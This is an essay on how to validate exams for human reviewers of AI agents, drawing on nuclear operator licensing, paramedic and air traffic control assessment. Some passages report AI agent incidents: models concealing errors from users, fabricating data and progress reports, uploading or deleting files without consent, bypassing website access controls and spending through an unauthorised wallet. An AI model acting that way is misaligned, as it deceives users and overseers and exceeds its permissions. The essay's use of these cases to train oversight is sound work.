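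The record of the *system in force* identifies the model or software build, its instructions, the settings that shaped its behaviour and the approval of any important changes. An exam record also needs the screen version and the state of the queue.

The *sources relied on* are the inputs that materially affected the outcome, and where they came from. Here they include the original complaint and photo, and the company's rule on heat damage. The rule belongs in the bundle because the answer key depends on it.

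The *accountability record* names the person responsible for review and escalation and lists the checks made and the reasons for later changes. In an exam, it would show who scored each rubric row, who approved the item and what happened on appeal. The examiner must also add the answer key and the rubric version. Bouzoukas has no reason to mention these because a decision at work has no answer key.

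*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools for investigators. These records overlap heavily with the timed trail and the record of the system in use.

The software around the agent should write the log, not the agent. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that during the training of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, many instances of the model added instructions to their own working summaries to conceal mistakes from the user. If an agent like that supplied the record of an exam, a candidate could lose points for missing something the agent had also hidden from the examiner.

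Bouzoukas also proposes a "proof drill" to test whether the records are good enough, in which a team reconstructs one recent case within a fixed time. He suggests 72 hours as a possible starting point. An examining body could pick an old score at random and give the bundle to a rater who wasn't at the exam. If the rater can't work out how the candidate earned the score, the bundle is missing something. Bouzoukas gives no results from companies that have tried his drill, but the exam version would take little effort to try.

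### Measuring too little, or something else

A complete record can still support the wrong conclusion. *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 paper by the psychologist Samuel Messick, described two threats to validity that he thought were present in every test. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test leaves out important parts of the competence. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, something other than the competence affects the scores.

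The complaint exam could easily be too narrow. If all five planted errors were hazards wrongly marked low priority, a candidate could pass by scanning for words like "hot" and "smoke". The examiner would not learn whether she notices a complaint sent to the wrong department or a summary with an invented fact. Even a varied set of errors would not test whether she can recognize when to stop the agent altogether, because none of the 40 cases requires it. The examiner can add a session in which errors pile up until stopping is the right decision, or leave that ability off the certificate.

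Irrelevant factors can make a test too hard for some people. If a candidate has seen the brown plug but spends three minutes looking for the button that changes the priority, the exam has measured her speed with the interface. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge with so much difficult reading that poor readers score too low. He allows an exception when the only aim is to predict performance in a job that also requires reading. By the same logic, an employer hiring someone to use this particular screen may count speed with it, but a certificate of general competence in supervising AI agents should not depend on it. A practice session before the exam would reduce the problem. The examiner could also time some routine actions on easy cases to see which candidates are slow even when the case is easy.

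Irrelevant factors can also make a test too easy. Messick warns of stray clues in the format of a task, and of material that some people already know. Realistic simulations can have this problem too, because people use contextual clues to work through complicated situations. If an examiner types the five wrong summaries by hand, they may be longer than the agent's own or punctuated differently, and an alert candidate will spot them without reading the complaints. It is safer to have the agent produce the errors, for instance by changing its instructions, and then to check that the style matches. A reviewer who used to handle charger returns has real knowledge of chargers, but it would lead the examiner to overestimate how well she reviews complaints about kettles.

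### Attention and reasons

An assessor can tell from a log that the candidate opened the photo at minute 46 and kept it open for 40 seconds, but not whether she studied the plug. Mislevy and colleagues met the same problem in an online research task for students, where they recorded the time spent on each source and called it an imperfect indicator of whether students had read the text. Eye-tracking would help somewhat, although a person can look straight at a brown plug without noticing it.

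A candidate who accepts one of the 35 correct outputs leaves the same record whether she weighed the complaint carefully or clicked through. Only the five planted errors can distinguish careful review from clicking through, and even when she catches one, the record doesn't show why. She may have recognised the case from a colleague's description, or been vaguely suspicious of cases about chargers.

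The obvious remedy is to ask her to explain. The designers of the hygienists' test had good reason to do this, because much of the important work in their field, such as noticing a cue or forming a hypothesis, leaves no trace in normal practice. They concluded that work showing these steps gives more direct evidence of a person's thinking than a sequence of actions, so they had examinees fill in a summary form after assessing a patient. An explanation can also show that an operator's unusual action had a sensible basis, or that a correct one was a lucky guess.

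But explanations bring in new errors. Messick notes that skill in communicating can contaminate a test of knowledge. People also make up plausible reasons after the event, often sincerely. Asking for an explanation can also change the behaviour the examiner wants to observe. A reviewer who has to justify every acceptance will check more carefully than she would at work. If the examiner asks for reasons only when an output is wrong, the question reveals the error.

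A short note with each intervention seems a reasonable compromise. The safety team would need one anyway, so writing it is part of the job. The rater should check that the note identifies the heat damage and its location in the complaint, and ignore spelling and style. If the note conflicts with the log, as when the candidate mentions a photo she never opened, the rater should rely on the log. In this example the note earns rubric points but can't turn a pass into a fail.

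Longer explanations are better suited to trials of the exam, before anyone's certificate depends on it. Messick suggests asking people to think aloud during field trials. If experienced reviewers say they caught case 23 because its summary looked odd, the examiner has found an unintended clue and can fix the case.

### Four steps from a score to a decision

Messick's threats help an examiner criticise a test, but not decide which weakness to investigate first. Kane's later framework divides the validity argument into four inferences, each of which can fail even if the others hold. Cook and Hatala (2016) explain these inferences for medical simulation in *Validation of educational assessments*.

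*Scoring* is the step from what the candidate did to the points on the rubric. It fails if the answer key is wrong, the clock is slow, or a rater rewards confident language. *Generalisation* is the step from these 40 cases to all the cases the exam might have contained. It fails if the candidate would have failed with a different set of five planted errors. *Extrapolation* is the step from the exam to real work. Like Sherry and Bashatah's test pilots, the reviewer expects something to go wrong. One output in eight is wrong in the example, while an agent in use at a company might make one serious error in several hundred cases. Someone who stays alert for 80 minutes in the exam may not stay alert during routine work.

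The *decision* is the step from expected performance to an action, such as letting the reviewer work alone. It can be wrong even when the score is accurate. Cook and Hatala illustrate this with a blood test for prostate cancer. The test is reliable and strongly associated with the disease, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because in many patients it leads to unnecessary biopsies, anxiety and treatment. An operator certificate could do harm in a similar way if the employer responded to a pass by removing the second reviewer.

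*Applying Kane's validity framework to a simulation based assessment of clinical competence* (Tavares, Brydges and colleagues, 2017) tested all four inferences on a certifying exam for paramedics in Ontario. Each of the 125 candidates handled seven 12-minute simulated emergencies, with two raters at each. To pass, candidates had to reach the pass mark on each of seven dimensions, so good communication could not compensate for poor decision-making.

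The evidence for scoring was strong, with agreement between raters averaging 0.91 across the seven stations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The evidence for generalisation was acceptable but weaker, with an overall reliability of 0.70. General differences between candidates accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, while about 20% came from particular candidates doing better or worse at particular stations. A paramedic who managed one emergency well might therefore struggle with the next, so a single charger case is a poor basis for judging a reviewer.

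The results did not support extrapolation from exam scores to errors at work. The researchers followed 107 successful candidates for 210 days, during which they made 198 recorded errors in 24,880 patient contacts. Correlations between exam scores and errors ranged from −0.12 to 0.00, and none was statistically significant. The exam may still have worked, because the follow-up excluded the weakest candidates, who had failed, and with fewer than two errors per person on average there was little variation to predict. The error counts also relied partly on the paramedics' own records. Earlier studies had found that scores from the same rating scale agreed with ratings of performance at work, though two ratings on one scale may agree for reasons unrelated to patient safety.

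The researchers considered the decision step supported, partly because error rates were low. Paramedics who passed the new exam averaged 1.8 errors, compared with 2.1 among those certified under an earlier one, and the difference was not significant. This is rather thin support, because two exams that both select poorly could also produce similar error rates.

Extrapolation is probably harder for AI operators. A paramedic in a simulation does roughly the same work as on a shift, whereas the complaint exam removes most of the monotony of a reviewer's day. Cook and Hatala advise listing the assumptions behind a test and checking the most questionable ones first. For the complaint exam, that means finding out, before spending more money on refining the rubric, whether people who pass still catch errors months later.

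### Where scenarios come from

The Ontario examiners built their cases from real patient encounters. A committee of eight coordinators compared the cases with the official treatment directives, skills and competencies that a new paramedic needs. The seven stations covered 7 of 13 relevant directives and 58 of 69 competencies. People designing an operator exam can use the same method, building scenarios from real incidents and checking them against a list of what the job requires. Without the list, they will fill the scenario bank with the failures they remember best.

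The number of reported AI agent incidents that can be used in test scenarios has grown quickly. OpenAI had published 19 reports of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that these reports describe what happened, any harm and how the company discovered the problem. An item writer can move a reported failure into another setting and keep its structure.

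In one report, a model could not find earnings figures for a California county, so it invented them and presented them as data from the requested source. In the complaint exam, the agent could fail to find a charger's safety record and invent a passing test result. The cue would be a reference number that matches no record. In another report, a model uploaded a file to the internet without asking because the user wanted a citation from the web. The complaint agent could post a customer's photo on a public site to link to it. OpenAI's alignment blog also describes an assistant that repeatedly promised background work and fabricated its progress. A particularly good item based on this would have the agent state that it has alerted the safety team when the list of sent messages is empty.

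Public databases are another source. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes a model that deleted users' files and databases without consent. The OECD labels the entry's explanation as AI-generated, so an examiner should check the underlying news reports before basing an answer key on it.

An incident report is only raw material for a test scenario, because it usually doesn't include an operator. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September cases arose largely during development and testing. The company added four more incidents in October. All four had happened in June, but it learned of three of them only in August or September. Quite possibly no one had a useful cue on their screen at the time. The item writer has to add a cue, a boundary condition and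 enough time to act.

The choice of screen can make an item much harder. One model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In its written reasoning, it had questioned several times whether this was ethical. An operator who could see that reasoning would have had a clear warning, while one who saw only the finished table would have had to wonder where the data came from.

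OpenAI warns that its reports describe individual instances and don't indicate how often models misbehave. A scenario bank built only from them would contain too many spectacular failures and too few dull ones, such as complaints sent to the wrong department. A company's own record of corrected outputs is a better guide to how common each kind is. Candidates can also read published incidents, so the details need to change. The Ontario examiners used the same cases for six days and altered only surface features, such as whether the patient was at home or in a public place. That may not be enough for a case that has been in the newspapers.

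### Why a scenario bank ages

A scenario based on a past incident reflects the system as it was then. In June 2026, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September and published it in October. By then, GPT-6 Astra had replaced that family as its flagship, and the company had strengthened its security and monitoring in response to such incidents. An item based on this incident may still test a useful habit, but the examiner can't assume that the current model fails in the same way.

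The charger case could go out of date just as quickly. A better model might include the brown plug in its summary, and the examiner would then be planting an error the agent no longer makes. Reviewers who prepare for the exam would learn to look in the wrong place. The examiner may still have a reason to keep the item, since even a rare miss could start a fire, but the item should no longer represent the agent's typical mistakes.

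Changes to the interface are easier to overlook because the complaint and the answer key stay the same. Nearly everyone will catch the error if the new screen highlights words about heat, but fewer people will if it puts the photo behind an extra click. The pass rate may therefore rise after an update even if the reviewers haven't improved. A model's performance can also drift over time, as Gaube and colleagues point out, so a scenario bank can become outdated without any announced update.

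Cook and Hatala write that validity evidence strictly applies only to the purpose, context and group of people for which it was collected. In practice, examiners reuse older evidence and have to judge whether the differences matter. They can't afford to repeat every study after each software update, but they can run a smaller check. Each scenario should list the versions of the model, screen and company rules it was written for. After an update, the examiner can run the 40 complaints through the new agent, compare its errors with the old agent's, and have a few experienced reviewers try the session again. Examiners should revise or retire cases that have become trivial or impossible. They should also archive the old versions, because a candidate who appeals a result needs to see the screen she used.

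## An examination manual in force: the nuclear control-room simulator test

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses control-room operators at American nuclear plants and publishes the rules for examining them. Revision 12 of its *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (Scheetz, Buchanan et al., 2021) has applied to initial licensing exams since 17 March 2022. It covers much of what had to be invented for the overheating-charger example, including how to write a scenario, when an action comes too late, how many points to deduct for a mistake and who may overrule the total. Under an earlier revision, one applicant disputed her result before three judges, who went through part of her test almost second by second.

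Federal regulations require the NRC to use the version of the examination manual that was in effect six months before the exam. Reactor operators work the controls, and senior reactor operators may also direct them. Applicants for both licences take a written exam, a walkthrough in which they perform single tasks, and a simulator test. In the simulator test, a crew of typically three works through two or three scenarios of roughly 60 to 90 minutes each. The examiners grade each applicant individually.

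The scoring method appears unchanged since 2021. A correction sheet fixed a few sentences in September 2022. The NRC clarified the rules on critical tasks in October 2022 in its *Operator Licensing Program Feedback*, a running list of questions and answers. In March 2023 it added an answer about its power to fail someone with a passing grade. The record of changes runs to September 2025 and lists no new point deductions.

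### Building a scenario

A scenario writer first decides what the scenario should test, then chooses the plant's starting condition. This condition should be typical, so a pump may be out of service or a maintenance job half finished, whether or not these details matter later. The NRC wants writers to change the details often so that applicants cannot use them to guess the coming failure.

The scenario then needs a sequence of events. Faults that develop gradually are particularly useful, such as a small leak that grows or a pump that vibrates before it breaks down. A pipe that bursts without warning leaves the crew little to do except watch, so the examiner learns little about them. At least one fault must affect the crew's work after they have started the emergency procedures, and it should influence their strategy. For example, a backup pump that fails to start is a good choice if it was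 the only pump left, but not if several others are running.

If a second fault arrives too soon, it can hide the first, and the examiner can't tell whether the applicant would have noticed the first one. The NRC also advises against long gaps, since applicants know that something is coming and waiting for it may cause undue stress. It says starting a fault when the plant reaches a certain state or an operator takes a certain action is often more valid than following a strict timetable. By that logic, case 23 in the complaint exam would appear when the candidate finished case 22, instead of at minute 44. The fixed time is still defensible, because keeping up with the queue is part of the claim.

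An event counts towards an applicant's required minimum only if it requires the applicant to do something that an examiner can verify. Acknowledging an alarm doesn't count, nor does phoning a colleague elsewhere in the plant to turn a valve. Over the whole simulator test, an applicant for a reactor operator's licence must handle at least four failures of instruments or components and two major upsets, and must once take manual control of a function that normally runs automatically. For every event, the scenario's writer lists the cues and expected actions in order and leaves a blank column for the examiner to write the times. The writer must name the specific steps and, where possible, the readings at which they are due, because an entry such as "Performs actions in accordance with Procedure XXXXX" is inadequate.

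These counts don't guarantee the right difficulty, because two scenarios with the same number of faults can differ greatly in how much analysis they require. A trained examiner therefore has to judge each scenario, and someone has to run it on the simulator beforehand. Most of the numerical targets are flexible for the same reason. The exception is the minimum of two critical tasks per scenario, which its author must identify in advance.

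Authors may take scenarios from a bank but must modify them significantly. At least two events must be ones not used in the plant's previous two licensing exams, and applicants must not be able to recognise the scenario from its opening or the order of its faults. An event from the plant's own practice exam may be reused only if it now requires significantly different actions. Authors should also vary the early warning signs, because if a small steam generator leak always came before a large one, applicants would learn to prepare for the large one.

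Several crews may take the same scenario on the same day if the examiners keep them apart. The NRC does not allow reuse on the following day, even if the applicants sign a confidentiality agreement, because it considers a ban the best protection against leaks. Writing new scenarios for each day is expensive, but a ban is easier to enforce than a promise of silence among colleagues. The paramedic examiners in Ontario accepted the risk of leaks and used the same cases for six days.

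### Critical tasks and the standard nobody can fail

A task is critical if it directly restores a safety function, if the emergency procedures call for it and the overall response depends on it, or if it prevents a new threat to plant safety. Taking over from an automatic safety system is critical only when the automatic function has failed. If the manual controls have failed too and no action would help, the task can't be critical.

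The NRC requires four elements. The right-hand column shows how they apply to a fault that later became important at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where a faulty instrument opened a relief valve that should have stayed shut.

| Element | Requirement | A relief valve that opens by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | A signal that the action is due, such as an alarm, a colleague's report or a step in a procedure | Pressure in the reactor's cooling system falls |
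| Feedback | Information, during the task, about the effect of acting or failing to act | Pressure recovers or keeps falling |
| Success path | A way to complete the task in this scenario, despite everything else that has failed | The switch still closes the valve |
| Measurable standard | An observable action and an objective limit for completing it | The valve is shut before the reactor shuts down automatically at 1,960 pounds per square inch (psi) |

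The fourth element is the easiest to get wrong. The NRC's example is the instruction "if pressure falls below 1,400 psi, start pump XYZ". An operator who waits until the pressure is 0 psi and then starts the pump has still followed it, because the instruction gives a starting point but no deadline. The NRC suggests that authors ask how an applicant could fail the task, which is a good question for any scenario test. "The reviewer corrects the wrong priority" has the same flaw until someone adds a deadline, such as the case closing at minute 52.

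The best boundary conditions are points where something changes in the plant or in the crew's response, such as the loss of a safety function or the need to switch to a different emergency procedure. If no such point exists, the chief examiner and the plant can agree on a reasonable time limit, though this is more arbitrary because nothing may happen when it runs out.

The NRC doesn't allow "understanding" or observing that a system has responded as expected as the standard for a critical task, because an examiner can't measure either objectively during a scenario. An operator may understand a falling pressure and do nothing about it, or may close the right valve only because a colleague has just looked at it. The examiner has to choose as the standard an action that understanding should lead to.

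Elsewhere in the grading, an applicant can still lose points on understanding by answering a follow-up question wrongly, leaving a mistaken statement uncorrected, or delaying long enough to make the crew's job harder. A pause alone is not evidence of ignorance, because the industry trains operators to stop and think before they act. An examiner of AI operators could grade the first ability in Article 14, understanding the system's capacities and limitations, the same way.

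Scenario writers can't foresee everything an applicant might do. If an applicant unnecessarily creates a serious threat to safety, the examiners may identify a new critical task after the scenario, using the same criteria. Without this rule, an applicant who endangered the plant in an unforeseen way could still pass. But the examiners then define the new task already knowing who has failed it.

### From deductions to a pass

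The simulator test covers four competencies for reactor operators and two more for senior operators. Each competency has three or four *rating factors*, such as whether the applicant found and operated the controls accurately and in time. Every factor starts at 3 points.

Examiners deduct 1 point from a factor's score for an ordinary deficiency. They deduct 2 for a significant one, such as causing an automatic shutdown that a correct response would have avoided, or an unplanned change of more than 10% of the reactor's rated power. They deduct all 3 for a critical deficiency, which means failing a critical task. No factor's score can fall below 0. Examiners may count one mistake against at most two factors, which must belong to different competencies.

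Communication is scored more leniently. The first deficiency in a factor has no effect on the score, the second lowers it to 2, the third has no further effect, and the fourth lowers it to 1, where it stays. Mishearing a colleague carries no penalty if the crew corrects the error through its normal practice of repeating messages.

The examiner multiplies each factor's score by a weight printed on the form and adds the results to get a grade for the competency. To pass, an applicant must have no more than one critical deficiency and a grade above 1.8 in every competency. The only exception is for communication, where a grade above 1.0 is enough if every other grade is at least 2.0.

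Suppose an applicant for a reactor operator's licence closes a relief valve only after the reactor has shut down. She is also late to notice a drifting water level, skips a step in a procedure and gives two incomplete reports.

| Competency | Deficiencies | Scores × weights | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | One ordinary | (2 × 0.33) + (3 × 0.34) + (3 × 0.33) | 2.67 |
| Procedures | One ordinary | (3 × 0.33) + (2 × 0.34) + (3 × 0.33) | 2.66 |
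| Controls | One critical | (0 × 0.34) + (3 × 0.33) + (3 × 0.33) | 1.98 |
| Communication | Two ordinary, in the same factor | (2 × 0.34) + (3 × 0.33) + (3 × 0.33) | 2.66 |

She passes, but a second critical deficiency would fail her whatever her grades were. The NRC is more lenient here than the complaint exam, where letting the charger case close is an automatic fail. But an NRC applicant faces at least two critical tasks in each scenario, so a single miss is weaker evidence about her ability than it would be in an exam with only one.

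Now suppose she also misjudges why a pump has stopped. If the examiner counts this as a gap in her understanding of how the system works, her controls grade drops to 1.65 and she fails. If the examiner counts it as an error of diagnosis, her diagnosis grade drops to 2.33 and she passes. The NRC tries to separate the two by putting knowledge of automatic actions under controls and the reading of alarms and instruments under diagnosis, but one wrong idea about a pump can involve both. The licence then depends on how an examiner classifies a minor mistake. Studies of raters can test whether two examiners would classify it the same way.

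Rounding can decide whether an applicant qualifies for the exception for poor communication. A controls grade of 1.98 is too low to qualify. Scores of 0, 3 and 3 average exactly 2, which would be enough, but they can produce a 1.98 because the form rounds three equal weights to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Few applicants should ever rely on the exception, because a reactor operator needs at least eight communication deficiencies to fall to 1.8 or below.

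### Missing observations, helpful colleagues and overruled totals

Sometimes an examiner can't grade a factor because the simulator broke down, an event didn't go as planned or another applicant stepped in. The examiner then marks the factor "not observed", its weight becomes zero, and the weights of the other factors in that competency rise to compensate. This can change the result. If nobody saw the invented applicant take manual control of an automatic function, her two remaining controls factors count for half each. Her grade becomes (0 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.5), or 1.50, and she fails, although she passed before with the same performance.

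The NRC has a partial safeguard: if more than one factor in a competency is missing, or more than two overall, the regional office must consult headquarters about whether the test supports a decision. But in this example, one missing factor was enough to cause the problem. Giving the candidate a replacement case, as in the complaint exam, avoids it.

An applicant remains accountable for a critical or significant error that a colleague corrects. If she leaves a relief valve open and someone else shuts it, the examiners must work out what would have happened if the valve had stayed open. The rule makes sense because that colleague may not be on her next shift, but examiners have to judge events that never happened, and that judgement is harder to check than a log. An applicant loses no marks, however, for a mistaken statement about the plant if she corrects it herself, from her own knowledge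 or by looking it up, before she acts on it and before the next event begins.

The examiner can also recommend a result that contradicts the total. Someone with a passing grade may fail because of a deficiency with serious safety consequences, and someone with a failing grade may pass if the deficiencies had minimal or no consequences. The examiner must justify this in writing, and the regional office must get written agreement from headquarters before it acts. Some discretion is sensible because so much can depend on one classification. Requiring headquarters to agree makes it harder to use that discretion for or against a particular person.

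The examiners document every deficiency. If one contributed to a failure, they record the task, the wrong action, the missing knowledge or ability, the consequences, any follow-up questions and answers, and the correct action with its source. They support this with simulator printouts where possible. They also revise the scenario sheets to show what happened instead of what they had planned. Together these records are close to an evidence bundle, which someone might need in a dispute like the one at Vogtle.

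### The Vogtle licence

Charlissa Smith, who worked at Vogtle, applied for a senior operator's licence in 2011. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Initial Decision* (2014), a ruling by one of the NRC's own hearing panels, she and five colleagues passed the simulator test that spring but failed the written exam. Their employer asked the NRC to excuse the other five from repeating the simulator test. NRC staff discouraged it from making the same request for Smith, so she retook both parts in 2012, passing the written exam but failing the simulator test.

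Under an earlier revision of the manual, then in force, examiners scored each factor from 1 to 3 and deducted two points for an error on a critical task. Smith's communication grade was 1.20, so she needed 2.00 in every other competency. She scored 1.70 in diagnosis and 1.99 in controls.

She asked for a review, and the NRC appointed three reviewers from outside the region that had tested her. Their drafts in September and early October 2012 concluded that she had passed. The original examiners then sent comments arguing that the failure should stand. The head of the licensing branch pointed out in an email which changes would sustain the failure, and the reviewers adopted them. The judges later concluded that this pressure had unduly influenced the result.

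One dispute was about double counting. The examiners had counted each mistake under a single rating factor, for Smith and everyone else, but the reviewers counted several of hers under two. Some other NRC regions routinely graded this way, and the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board found that the manual could be read to permit either method. The Board objected to the double counting in Smith's case because she was the only person in her class whom the NRC graded by the stricter method.

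The other dispute was about the relief valve. During a scenario, an instrument wrongly showed high pressure and the valve opened. Smith meant to close it but turned the switch the wrong way. The applicant acting as her supervisor shouted at her to shut the valve, without saying which one, and she closed it. Pressure had fallen from a normal 2,235 psi to about 2,147, still well above the 1,960 at which the reactor would have shut down. The pressure was recovering within half a minute of the fault.

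Nobody had listed this as a critical task in advance, and the examiners first graded it as an ordinary error. They proposed to make it critical only after Smith asked for a review. The reviewers agreed, on the assumption that without the shout she would have let the leak continue. The judges found it more likely that she would have closed a second valve on the same line, because she had already noticed it had failed to close by itself. They also pointed out that the supervisor's unclear order was an error in the same event. The examiners did not treat that error as critical, and he received his licence.

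The examiners hadn't seen Smith turn the switch the wrong way. They learned of it when she told them during questioning afterwards. The judges used the simulator's log, which had a row for about every second, to work out that the shout probably came about 15 seconds into the event, whereas the examiners' report had put it at about 30. The hearing also brought out the reviewers' drafts, although the NRC had told Smith that no revised grade sheet existed.

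Removing the double counting brought her controls grade to 1.99, 0.01 short of a pass. Her three scores were then 1, 3 and 2, which average exactly 2, so the shortfall came from rounding in the weights. The judges passed her on a different basis, by also treating the valve error as an ordinary one, which raised the grade to 2.33.

Smith had also complained of bias because two of her three examiners in 2012 had tested her in 2011. In a summary filed for the hearing, the NRC (2013) reported that a manager from the same region could not substantiate the complaint. The judges disagreed and held that neither examiner should have taken part, because both had already concluded that she was an unsafe operator.

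In March 2014 the Board ordered the NRC to issue the licence, subject to the usual remaining checks, such as health, and the NRC issued it. *Commendable Effort* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes how the agency then voluntarily reviewed its process. A team from all four regions and headquarters made 23 recommendations. They covered consistent grading, requests to skip parts already passed, reviews of contested results and the choice of examiners. The NRC adopted 22 of them in 2015.

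Revision 12 would have prevented the double counting that hurt Smith most, because it forbids deducting points for one mistake under two factors in the same competency. However, examiners can still add a critical task after the test, and failing one now loses three points instead of two. With scores of 0, 3 and 2, Smith's controls grade would have been 1.65, a fail however well she communicated. An examining body that copies this rule should decide on late additions before anyone adds up the points, and apply them to everyone who took the scenario.

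### What carries over to AI operators

Much of the precision in the nuclear exam comes from written procedures, which the examiner uses to determine which actions to expect, which of them are critical and often when they are too late. The complaint reviewer has the company's rule on heat damage, but an office worker whose agent wants to buy an airport lounge pass usually has no rule. The employer would have to write one before an examiner could fairly grade the decision, and doing so would be worthwhile even without an exam. No procedure could settle every case in which a radiologist assesses a borderline shadow, and deducting fixed points for disagreement would be hard to justify.

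The second advantage is that the simulator is predictable. Authors can run a scenario beforehand and expect the plant to behave the same way in the exam, and the NRC forbids them to alter the simulator's model to get a desired effect. An AI agent may respond differently to the same complaint each time. The complaint exam avoids this by replaying stored outputs, but these can't change when someone tries to redirect the agent mid-task. The examiner could store continuations for the most likely interventions. Any other intervention would need a live agent, which would make the results less comparable.

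The charger case also fails the NRC's requirement for feedback. It has a cue, a success path and a measurable standard, but a candidate who accepts the low priority gets no sign that things are getting worse. The NRC excludes emergency classification from critical tasks because an applicant who chooses the wrong level gets no feedback. An AI exam can't apply this requirement so strictly, because the most damaging errors may be exactly those that show no sign of trouble. But failing a candidate on one such case is harsh, since without feedback she has no second chance. Testing several silent errors of similar importance and allowing one miss would be fairer than relying on the charger case alone.

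The advice against long quiet periods should not carry over at all to exams for people who review AI outputs. It suits control-room applicants because the NRC wants to see them diagnose and act. But an exam that kept reviewers busy with one fault after another would miss the kind of decline that Anthropic's testers showed over long sessions.

An AI exam also has to count events that require no action, and the nuclear exam does offer a model for penalising false alarms. Senior applicants lose points for applying an irrelevant operating limit, and when no limit applies to an event, they show competence by not invoking one. A controlled reduction in power made out of caution doesn't count as a significant deficiency. By analogy, a reviewer who puts a harmless complaint on hold should lose fewer points than one who stops the whole agent.

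The rule about helpful colleagues also works well for automatic safeguards. If a candidate approves a dangerous command and a filter blocks it, the examiner should still record the error, because her next employer may not have that filter.

The NRC does not expect its manual to suit every reactor. In *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026), interim guidance for plants licensed under a new set of rules, NRC staff concluded that using the manual's methods at these plants would require exemptions and substantial deviations, because the operators' jobs will probably be different. The plants can instead base their exams on an analysis of their own operators' tasks. The staff expect these exams to be smaller, since safety should depend less on the operator. The same reasoning would justify a larger exam for someone who is the only check on an AI system.

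AI systems differ from one another at least as much as reactors do, so it makes more sense to copy this approach than the 1.8 threshold. The NRC guidance asks each plant to match every task with a way of testing it and to list the knowledge, skills and abilities that no test covers. For the complaint reviewer, that list would include knowing when to stop the agent altogether, and an employer should see the list alongside the passing result.

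## Studies of examiners and answer keys: whether the score depends on who marks

Charlissa Smith's licence depended on whether one wrong turn of a switch counted as an ordinary error or a critical one, and qualified people disagreed about which it was. To measure how common such disagreement is, researchers have several examiners mark the same performance independently. A recent study did this in air traffic control, with AI agents among the candidates.

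### One marking scheme for trainees and AI agents

NATS, the main provider of air traffic control in the UK, trains new controllers in a five-month basic course with about 30 simulator exercises. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the course's exam for AI agents that control simulated traffic on their own. Although nobody in the study supervised an AI system, it is relevant to operator exams because the marking scheme comes from a regulated exam for people, and the researchers tested how consistently instructors apply the scheme.

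The course assesses six competencies. They are safety, controlling (giving aircraft effective instructions), planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication with pilots, and human factors such as resilience after a mistake. The researchers left out the last two for the agents. Instructors grade each competency on four levels:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fully achieved | No reservations |
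| Mostly achieved | Some minor errors |
| Partly achieved | Significant errors and cause for concern |
| Not achieved | Major errors, or little sign of technique |

In the final exam the candidate handles three half-hour simulations. An instructor watches each one and writes a report that justifies every grade. A certified assessor then reads the three reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. To pass, the candidate must be satisfactory in every competency.

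NATS uses neither a total score nor a pass score, whereas the NRC has a total that an examiner can overrule only with headquarters' agreement. The NATS assessor looks into every grade below "fully achieved", will usually forgive a small isolated error, and may fail someone for a pattern of repeated ones. The written reports therefore matter a great deal, because someone who doubts a grade can check the cases they describe. For example, the assessor's summary for Hawk, an agent built on rules drawn from expert interviews, recorded three cases in which aircraft missed their agreed exit levels, and noted that in the worst case Hawk had not tried to circle the aircraft to lose height.

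Controllers on the course must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. More surprisingly, Falcon, an agent that searches for efficient routes, never broke that limit in its three exercises, but its assessor graded it unsatisfactory on safety. Hawk also never broke the limit and got the same grade, for one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

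The course teaches a fail-safe technique, in which every instruction should leave the aircraft safe even if the controller never gives another. Suppose a controller lets one aircraft climb towards another's level, meaning to stop it in time. Even if she stops it and nothing happens, a slow pilot or a change in the wind could have brought the two together. She could have avoided that risk by clearing the first aircraft only to a level 1,000 feet below the second. By August 2025, after revisions, Hawk was satisfactory in the other three competencies but still not in safety.

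The complaint exam has no equivalent. A reviewer who accepts a vague summary without opening the complaint faces no penalty if the summary happens to be right. An examiner could impose one, as the NATS assessors would, but only if raters can agree on which summaries were vague enough to need checking.

### What a correlation of 0.59 supports

To test whether instructors agreed, Carvell and colleagues replayed recordings of human trainees alongside runs by the agents. At least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 scenarios. The mean Spearman's rho was 0.59 and Kendall's W was 0.64.

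*Spearman's rho* measures how similarly two instructors' scores rank the runs from best to worst. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The figure of 0.59 is the average over pairs of instructors.

*Kendall's W* measures agreement among all the instructors at once. It uses the total of the ranks they gave each run. If they all agree, the best run gets a very low total and the worst a very high one, whereas random ranking gives similar totals. W is the spread of the totals as a share of the largest possible spread, so it runs from 0 to 1.

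The second figure adds almost nothing to the first. With *m* instructors and no tied ranks,

W = (1 + (m − 1) × mean rho) / m

and for seven instructors and a mean rho of 0.59 this gives 0.65. A reader who sees both numbers should count them as one result.

The researchers also shuffled each scenario's scores many times, and the real agreement was far outside the range that shuffling produced. The instructors were therefore not marking at random, though an exam needs more consistency than that. It is more useful to know that they marked the agents' runs about as consistently as the trainees', which suggests that an unfamiliar style of work didn't make their marking less consistent.

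None of this is enough for a pass-fail decision about one person based on one instructor's marks. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark sits in the middle. Two instructors whose rankings correlate at 0.59 would then agree on whether a run passes about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed coins. Rank correlations also ignore strictness. An instructor who marks everyone one level lower than her colleague does will fail more people, yet rho between them can still be 1. (This may not have been a large problem at NATS, since the researchers report similar results from a statistic that does take strictness into account.)

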